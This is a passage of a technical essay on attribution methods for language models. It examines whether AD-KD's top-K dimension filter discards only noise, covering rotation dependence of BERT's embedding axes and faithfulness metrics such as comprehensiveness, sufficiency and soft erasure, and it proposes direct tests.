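sum of kept scores = F(E) − F(E′) − sum of dropped scores

If all the scores add up to 0.45 and the kept ones add up to 0.38, a reader who takes the kept scores for the whole explanation misses 0.07 from the total.

Reporting the sum of the dropped dimensions' scores alongside the sum for the kept ones restores the total. The explanation would then list 0.38 from the kept dimensions and 0.07 from the dropped ones, ideally for each token separately. Adding up the dropped scores is better than subtracting 0.38 from 0.45, because subtraction would include any error from approximating the integral. The dropped scores can also sum to nearly zero when large effects cancel, such as 0.2 and −0.2, so the positive and negative sums are worth reporting separately.

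There is a precedent in research on images. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) splits a heatmap for the class "basketball" into a main component and a residue, and shows both so that readers can see what the main component leaves out.

AD-KD's token scores would not satisfy completeness even without the filter. However, for each token, the squared norms of the kept and dropped dimension scores add up to the squared norm of all the scores. If the kept scores have a norm of 0.4 and the dropped scores have a norm of 0.3, the full norm is √(0.16 + 0.09), or 0.5. A developer could use this to report how much of each token score the filter removes.

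### The same classifier on different axes

The 768 dimensions are the axes BERT uses to store a token's vector. Rotating the axes changes the numbers in the vector but preserves all lengths and angles. The list of low-scoring dimensions depends on the choice of axes, but the L2 norm stays the same under rotation.

If a token has two dimensions, and its displacement and average gradient are both (1, 0), then its scores are (1, 0) and the second dimension looks like noise. After a 45-degree rotation, the displacement and average gradient are both (0.71, 0.71), and the scores are (0.5, 0.5).

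| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Signed sum | 1 | 1 |
| L2 norm | 1 | 0.71 |
| Signed sum with K = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The function and its output are the same in both columns. A filter with K = 1 removes none of the token's contribution on the original axes but half of it on the rotated axes.

The signed sum stays the same because it is the dot product of the displacement and the average gradient, and rotating two vectors together does not change their dot product. Chormai and colleagues prove that, for a family of attribution methods that includes integrated gradients with a zero baseline, rotating the axes changes the individual scores but not their total.

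For any single token, the number of low-scoring dimensions depends almost entirely on the choice of axes. If one axis points along the token's displacement, the displacement is zero on the other 767, so their scores are zero too. By a standard result about symmetric matrices, other axes exist on which all 768 scores are equal. A token that contributes 0.384 could therefore have one score of 0.384 and 767 zeros, or 768 scores of 0.0005. However, all tokens share one set of axes, so a rotation that concentrates the scores of "weird" may spread out those of "and".

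Chormai and colleagues use this freedom to choose a small number of axes that together carry as much relevance as possible, averaged over a dataset. To find them, their method multiplies every component of the activation vector by every component of the average gradient, averages the resulting matrices over the dataset, and takes the leading eigenvectors of the symmetric part. A top-K filter instead keeps the model's own axes and selects among them separately for each token.

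A classifier that undoes a rotation before its first layer has a precedent. *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations* (2021) attributes a prediction to transformed inputs by placing the inverse transformation in front of the original model.

Many language models do not need the extra step. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove that one can rotate the embeddings and adjust the weight matrices so that every layer works on rotated vectors and the output stays the same. Each matrix that reads from the vectors first undoes the rotation, and each matrix that writes to them applies it again. The proof requires that the normalisation between layers only divides each vector by its length, which rotation does not change.

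Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean and multiplies each dimension by a learned scale. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that subtracting the mean gives a special role to the direction in which all the numbers rise equally. Ashkboos and colleagues move both operations into the neighbouring weight matrices before they rotate the model.

This procedure fits BERT less well. *QuaRot* (2024), which builds on the theorem, assumes that the model normalises before each block, but BERT normalises afterwards. BERT's learned scales therefore also act on the vector that the residual connection carries forward, and moving them into the next block's matrices would not account for that. As a result, BERT's computation depends somewhat more on its own axes than is the case in many newer models.

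Researchers who remove dimensions to make models smaller often choose new axes first. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the vectors onto their principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the vectors vary along them, and delete the lowest-ranked ones. This removed up to 25 per cent of the parameters of LLaMA-2 70B while preserving 99 per cent of its performance on tasks it had not been trained for.

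*On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space* (2019) similarly reduced older word embeddings from 300 dimensions to 200 principal components with no loss on similarity and classification tasks. The paper attributes this to redundancy and states that the result does not imply noise.

### Whether a trained model's axes are special

The best reply to the argument from rotation is that training may have given a model's axes a meaning, even though the model could have used any axes. If each dimension represented something specific, a low score would reflect a property of the classifier and not just of its coordinates.

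In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested whether the axes of a 200-million-parameter language model are arbitrary. They used kurtosis, which measures how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and the numbers in a vector should too if the model's features point in random directions. The actual kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

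They then rotated a version of the model whose normalisation has no preferred axes, and its loss hardly changed. Models trained with random rotations built in also performed as well as the original. A transformer can therefore work equally well on other axes, even though ordinary training favours the original ones.

Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models and the one used for BERT. Adam scales each weight's update using that weight's past gradients, so its updates depend on the axes. Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested this in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, using a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The kurtosis rose to more than 100 above that of a bell curve with Adam, but stayed at the bell-curve level throughout with stochastic gradient descent, whose updates do not depend on the axes. Adam needed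 about a sixteenth as many steps to reach the same loss.

Other work supports this account of Adam. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam trains models worse after some random rotations of their weights, and that rotating all the weights together does the most harm. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) classifies Adam, RMSProp and Lion as dependent on the axes inside an attention head, and plain gradient descent, Shampoo and Muon as independent of them.

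High kurtosis is limited support for the top-K filter, because a few outlier dimensions can produce it even if the other several hundred have no individual meaning.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, looked at all the axes of 12 language models. They gave two models the same sentences and matched each dimension of one to the most strongly correlated dimension of the other. They then measured the correlation of these pairs on new sentences. If the axes were arbitrary, rotating one model at random would not affect the result.

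Rotation lowered the correlation only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25 on average, but it did so in all 12 comparisons. It caused similar drops in how well dimensions matched brain scans of people reading the same sentences, and linguistic features such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is. But on every measure, a rotation chosen to maximise the match did much better than the model's own axes, although the gap was smaller for the brain scans. The paper calls the axes "partially canonical".

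One of their results is more favourable to filtering. They trained simple linear models to predict each linguistic feature from a language model's dimensions. In all 12 language models, the weights were concentrated on fewer dimensions with the model's own axes than with random ones. A task may therefore depend more on some dimensions than on others, as Wu and colleagues assume. But this does not show that the remaining dimensions are noise, because a linear model trained on the vectors may use different dimensions from the network itself.

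Two other studies found little or no preference for particular axes. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that the internal vectors of separately trained transformers differ by essentially a uniform random rotation. After estimating the rotation from a single batch of data, he could transfer tools for reading and steering one model to another without retraining. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained models with 12 layers and 768 dimensions, the same as BERT-base. Two models that differed only in their random starting point represented concepts in almost unrelated directions. He also inserted fixed rotations halfway through the network, and 25 training runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality.

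McCann's experiments go up to Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models at five sizes, including that one. By the end of training, the models' own axes gave correlations only 0.009 to 0.017 higher than random axes did. A preference that weak is compatible with a rotation that looks almost random, so these findings can be reconciled. The advantage was close to zero before training and grew mostly in the later stages, so training seems to create it.

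None of this research is conclusive for Wu and colleagues' filter. De Varda and colleagues left out the embedding layer, where AD-KD computes its scores, and did not test BERT. BERT's axes may matter more because of where it applies layer normalisation, but none of these studies measured by how much.

### Features spread over many dimensions

Elhage and colleagues note that a feature pointing in a random direction has about 1/√d of its size along each dimension, where d is the number of dimensions. If negative sentiment were such a feature in a model with 768 dimensions, each dimension would carry about 3.6 per cent of its size.

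Dimension scores are even smaller, because each is the product of two such numbers. Suppose a word's displacement and average gradient both point along the same random direction, and the word contributes 0.4 to the probability. The average dimension score is then 0.4/768, or about 0.0005, and the largest is around 0.005. A plot would show hundreds of scores close to zero, although together they add up to the word's whole contribution.

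In this example, the filter removes little of the signed sum at the settings Wu and colleagues used. It removes about 0.25 per cent of the 0.4 with K = 640 and about 7 per cent with K = 384. With K = 10, it removes about 90 per cent. A filter severe enough to sharpen the contrast substantially would therefore also remove most of a feature spread out in this way.

Language models probably spread many of their features across dimensions. One common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, so that each dimension contributes to many features. De Varda and colleagues cite researchers who recovered the grammatical structure of sentences from BERT's vectors, using a learned projection that combines many dimensions. De Varda and colleagues also list features, including sentiment, that earlier studies traced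 to single units or small groups of units, so some features are more spread out than others.

A random rotation could show whether the low-scoring dimensions in BERT depend on its axes. For each token, a program would take the displacement and the average gradient, rotate both at random, and multiply them again to get new dimension scores, without running the classifier again. In random axes, the numbers in both vectors nearly follow bell curves, so many of their products would be close to zero. If as many dimensions scored low across all tokens after rotation as before, the pattern Wu and colleagues observed would not be a property of BERT's own dimensions. If far fewer did, the pattern would depend on the original axes, but the classifier could still use the low-scoring dimensions.

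## Testing whether the discarded dimensions matter

Erasure tests remove a text's highest-scoring tokens and record how the prediction changes. A test of the top-K filter can do the same with dimensions, but erasure tests have well-known weaknesses.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted probability falls when the highest-scoring tokens are removed, and sufficiency is how much it falls when only those tokens are kept. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency close to zero, because its top tokens should be both necessary for the prediction and enough to produce it.

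Suppose a classifier gives "seem weird and distanced" a 0.95 probability of being *negative*. The table compares two made-up explanations, each consisting of two tokens from the phrase.

| Top tokens | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "weird", "distance" | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| "seem", "and" | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

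Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree. If either "weird" or "distance" alone is enough for a confident prediction, an explanation that picks only "weird" has excellent sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness, because the model can still make the prediction from "distance" after "weird" is removed.

*NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2025) reports comprehensiveness, the drop in probability when tokens are removed, for several models on SST-2, averaged over different shares of removed tokens. For BERT, the drop was 0.367 when tokens were removed in the order given by integrated gradients and 0.245 when they were removed in a random order. DecompX, a method built for models like BERT, reached 0.574. For LLaMA 2, integrated gradients did worse than a random order (0.220 against 0.256).

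Scoring tokens by their L1 norm may partly explain the weaker result on LLaMA 2. The norm ignores sign, so it can rank words that oppose the prediction as highly as words that support it, and removing an opposing word raises the prediction's probability. But the same norm worked for BERT. The two results are also not strictly comparable, because tokens were masked in BERT but deleted from LLaMA 2, which has no mask token.

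Sufficiency is the more relevant measure for the top-K filter. If the discarded dimensions are noise, the classifier should give nearly the same output when it receives only the K highest-scoring dimensions, with the rest set to baseline values, as it does with the full embedding. Replacing the K highest-scoring dimensions would reveal little about the rest, because with K = 640 it would overwrite five sixths of the embedding.

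### Inputs unlike those in training

The main objection to erasure tests is that a text with half its words masked is unlike anything the classifier saw during fine-tuning, so the output may change because the input is strange, even if the missing words did not matter. Madsen and colleagues found that RoBERTa classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning did worse on fully masked texts than always picking the most common class would.

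One way to make the masked texts resemble the training data is to mask the important tokens there too and train a new classifier. But this tests a different classifier from the one being explained, and the new one may have learned to use other words. The same problem would arise with dimensions. Retraining without BERT's two outlier dimensions would make them look almost dispensable, although the original classifier depends on them.

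Madsen and colleagues instead fine-tuned the classifier on both intact and masked texts. They left half the texts in each batch intact and masked a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in the other half. On 16 datasets this did not reduce performance on ordinary texts, although training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. They also compared the classifier's internal vectors for masked test texts with those for randomly masked validation texts. The test vectors were consistently within the range of the validation vectors only with the new training, and even then there were exceptions in a few datasets when all or nearly all tokens were masked.

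They then tested several attribution methods on these classifiers. The program masks the highest-scoring tokens, recalculates the scores for what remains, masks the next ones and continues until nothing is left. Recalculating matters because a second word can take over when the first disappears. The result is the area between the performance curve for this order and the curve for a random order, so a higher number is better. On SST-2 with RoBERTa-base, the results were:

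| Attribution method | Area between the curves (%) |
|---|---|
| Masking one token at a time | 51.6 |
| Integrated gradients, with signs | 31.8 |
| Integrated gradients, ignoring signs | 13.7 |
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 12.2 |
| Gradient times input, with signs | −3.7 |

Signed scores have an advantage here because masking only the words that support a label can push the classifier towards the opposite label. Madsen and colleagues let the reader decide whether the comparison is fair.

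Training on texts with missing tokens doesn't prepare a model for tokens with only some dimensions replaced. A developer could extend this training by also replacing random sets of dimensions with baseline values during fine-tuning. BERT's ordinary training already includes something similar called dropout, which sets a random tenth of the numbers in each embedding to zero at every step. The filter with K = 640 drops a sixth of the dimensions, so its inputs may be closer to those BERT was trained on than a text made of masks is.

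A classifier trained with some of its dimensions removed may depend less on each dimension, so the discarded ones could look dispensable because of that training. It would be safer to test both an ordinary classifier and one trained this way.

### Erasing part of a token

Removing whole tokens also ignores differences between their scores. If two methods both rank "weird" and "distance" highest, they get the same result even if one gives "weird" nearly all the credit. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposed soft erasure, which removes more of a token when its score is higher.

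Suppose token scores range from 0 to 1, and "weird" scores 0.9 while "and" scores 0.1. To measure comprehensiveness, the program sets each of the 768 numbers in "weird" to zero with a probability of 0.9 and each number in "and" with a probability of 0.1. On average, "weird" keeps about 77 numbers and "and" keeps about 691. To measure sufficiency, the program swaps the probabilities, so "weird" keeps most of its numbers. Every token's score affects the result, and nobody has to decide how many tokens count as important.

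Zhao and Aletras checked their measures by comparing real attributions with random scores for the same text. A good measure should usually rate the real attribution as more faithful. The table shows how often each measure did so, on average, across five attribution methods and four datasets.

| Measure | Whole tokens | Soft erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 39.4% | 52.9% |
| Sufficiency | 34.9% | 46.2% |

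Soft erasure is better on both measures, but random guessing would score 50 per cent. The improvement in comprehensiveness came from only two datasets, one of news articles and one of medical abstracts. On the sentiment data, the average rose from 40.9 to 43.1 per cent, but the score for integrated gradients fell from 53.5 to 39.5 per cent. Removing whole tokens was therefore the more reliable test for integrated gradients on sentiment data, the combination closest to the example of Wu and colleagues.

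Scores below 50 per cent may partly reflect the attributions themselves. In one medical abstract, Zhao and Aletras found that the top tokens included many repetitions of words like "from" and "in", while a random selection covered a wider range of words. In such cases, random scores may identify more useful evidence than the attributions do, and a measure that rates them higher would be correct.

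In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a bias in a later version of soft erasure for decoder-only models, which write text one token at a time. This version randomly keeps or removes each whole token, using the token's score as the probability of keeping it. A method with higher average scores therefore keeps more of the text, which can make the method look more faithful.

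The effect was large for an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA model on film reviews. Random scores kept an average of 80 words, while integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores got a sufficiency of 0.132 and integrated gradients got 0.089, where higher is better, so the random scores appeared to be the better explanation despite being meaningless.

Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to a single power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the text on average. Suppose one method gives the two tokens of a text scores of 0.64 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Without the correction, the first would keep 34 per cent of the tokens on average and the second 50 per cent. Taking the square root of the first method's scores turns them into 0.8 and 0.2, so both methods get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat this for shares from 5 to 95 per cent and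 combine the results.

After the correction, integrated gradients beat random scores on sufficiency for the film reviews with both LLaMA and Mistral. Random scores stayed slightly ahead on comprehensiveness for SST-2, by 0.008 for one model and 0.031 for the other. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text.

The same bias could affect the original version, because a method with higher average scores erases more embedding values in the comprehensiveness test. For one news article, Zhao and Aletras report a soft comprehensiveness of 0.997 for integrated gradients and 0.003 for random scores. Removing whole tokens gave 0.186 and 0.194, respectively. The wide gap between the soft results may come partly from differences in how much of the text was erased.

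Zhao and Aletras choose the dimensions within a token at random, and Huang and Chan keep or erase the whole token, so neither form of soft erasure tests a ranking of dimensions. Random selection within a token is still useful for testing the filter, because it provides a baseline for removing the low-scoring dimensions. The correction also applies here, so any comparison between two sets of dimensions has to remove equal amounts from each.

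### Why helping a student is a different test

Another way to judge attributions is to give them to a student model and see whether it improves. Nourbakhsh and colleagues did this for translation into English from German, French and Arabic. They used eight attribution methods to compute maps of how much each source word contributed to each word of the translation. They then fed the maps into the attention layers of untrained students, which learned from 220,000 sentence pairs per language.

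The table shows results when the program multiplied the student's attention scores by maps from Marian-MT, one of the two teachers. BLEU measures a translation's overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The encoder reads the source sentence, and cross-attention connects it to the translation.

| Language and location of the map | BLEU without a map | Integrated gradients | Teacher's attention |
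|---|---|---|---|
| German, encoder | 25.8 | 35.4 | 45.8 |
| French, encoder | 27.0 | 40.1 | 55.8 |
| German, cross-attention | 25.8 | 28.5 | 25.6 |
| French, cross-attention | 27.0 | 31.7 | 19.9 |

Attention does much better than integrated gradients in the encoder, but worse in cross-attention for both languages. The teacher and the kind of map are the same in both cases, so the reversal must come from where the map is inserted. The ranking therefore can't be a property of the teacher's reasoning, which doesn't depend on where a different model later receives the map.

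The maps also contain information about the answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed them from the reference translation and gave them to the student during testing as well as training, so a map could help by providing clues to the words to come. They describe this setting as idealised and use the scores only to compare methods. In a second experiment, they used the teacher's own translations as the target. Attention again did better in the encoder (75.4 against 67.3 for German), but those maps were also computed from the text the student had to produce.

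They then trained another small transformer to reproduce the maps. The better this transformer predicted a method's top three source words for each translated word, the more that method helped students, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97. A map may therefore help because it is easy for a transformer to imitate, which would favour attention maps regardless of what they reveal about the teacher.

A faithful explanation can harm a student model. Suppose the teacher model wrongly treats a director's name as a sign of a good film. A faithful attribution gives the name a high score, and a student that copies it learns the same mistake. An unfaithful attribution that highlights "dull" instead would teach the student more about film reviews, even though it misrepresents the teacher. For the same reason, AD-KD's accuracy gains are limited evidence about whether the dimensions its filter discards matter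 to the teacher.

### What the impossibility results imply for the filter

A theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues implies that a rule such as "the 128 lowest-scoring dimensions are unused" may do no better than guessing, because it relies only on complete and linear attributions.

They also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They measured how much the output varied when they moved each feature by up to 10 per cent of its range, then checked whether the size of the feature's attribution could predict that variation. Integrated gradients with 20 steps performed close to guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on images. None of the networks processed text, so the results for BERT could be different.

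Two things complicate applying the theorem to AD-KD. The theorem covers changes that stop short of the baseline value, but erasing a dimension sets it to that value. AD-KD's main results also use one integration step, and one-step scores do not satisfy completeness. With one step, a dimension's score divided by its displacement is the gradient at the input. If the score is almost zero and the displacement is large, the output is insensitive to tiny changes in that dimension but may still respond strongly to a larger one, as the saturation example showed.

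Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs instead. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model responds to small changes in a group of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark. The method would never report a response that doesn't exist and would detect a real one more than 90 per cent of the time, provided that the output cannot change faster than the input. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so testing every combined change to 128 dimensions is infeasible. But replacing all 128 with their baseline values is a single change and takes one run.

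### A direct test

The test needs only a finished classifier, such as BERT-base fine-tuned on SST-2, and the 872 texts of the development set. For each text and a chosen K:

1. Compute the dimension scores for the predicted class.
2. In every token, replace the 768 − K dimensions with the smallest absolute scores by their baseline values, and record the change in the output.
3. Repeat this 20 times with equally many dimensions chosen at random.
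4. Replace equally many of the highest-scoring dimensions, to confirm that the test can detect an effect.

The test takes 22 runs per text, or about 19,000 in all. The average should use the absolute size of each change, because rises in some texts would otherwise cancel falls in others. Recording the logit as well as the probability is useful because the probability barely changes when the classifier is very confident.

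The table gives three possible outcomes for K = 640, with invented numbers for the average change in probability.

| Low-scoring dimensions | Random dimensions | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.040 | The classifier hardly needs the discarded dimensions |
| 0.040 | 0.040 | A low score says nothing about use |
| 0.090 | 0.040 | The filter discards dimensions that matter more than most |

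The first outcome could be misleading if the low-scoring dimensions have small displacements. If 128 dimensions each move by 0.01, the embedding moves by a distance of 0.11. If 128 random dimensions each move by 0.05, it moves by 0.57, which should have a larger effect. A second comparison should therefore use random sets of dimensions that move the embedding equally far.

Dimensions that have nearly the same value in every token and in the baseline need a different replacement, such as zero. Otherwise the test hardly changes them and cannot show whether the classifier depends on them.

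The result may also depend on settings such as K and the step count. K should range from 734, the mildest filter in AD-KD, to well below 384. If the output holds steady and then changes abruptly as K falls, some of the discarded dimensions were probably backups for one another. If a dimension scores low with one step but high with enough steps for the scores to settle, and replacing it changes the output, the low score was an estimation error.

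Using the same baseline to compute the scores and to replace the discarded dimensions favours the scores. The test should therefore also use different baselines for the two steps, for example by computing scores with [PAD] and taking replacement values from [MASK].

Comparing the change in the output with the sum of the discarded scores would show whether those scores account for the effect of removing the dimensions. If the scores add up to 0.07 and the probability falls by 0.07, they account for it. If the probability falls by 0.30, the discarded dimensions probably interact with the kept ones, as the two inputs do in a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. The test should also include a filter that removes the same dimensions from every token, which would fit Wu and colleagues' argument better.

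### Testing the explanation with planted words

A classifier may use the discarded dimensions even if leaving them out produces a better ranking of tokens. Planted shortcuts can test the ranking separately, because the experimenter knows which tokens determine the label. The experimenter would compute the dimension scores once, then rank the tokens by L2 norm three times, using all 768 dimensions, the top K, and K random ones. If the filter removes noise, the planted tokens should rank higher with the top K than with all 768 or the random K.

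With K = 640, the ranking can hardly change, so an unchanged ranking would not be evidence that the discarded scores are noise. The comparison is informative at much smaller values, such as K = 100 or K = 10. If the planted tokens then fall in the ranking, the low scores contained some of the evidence.

None of the studies cited here has run either test on the filter. Kovaleva and colleagues came closest to running the first, but they erased only the two outlier positions of the input embeddings and did not choose them by attribution score.
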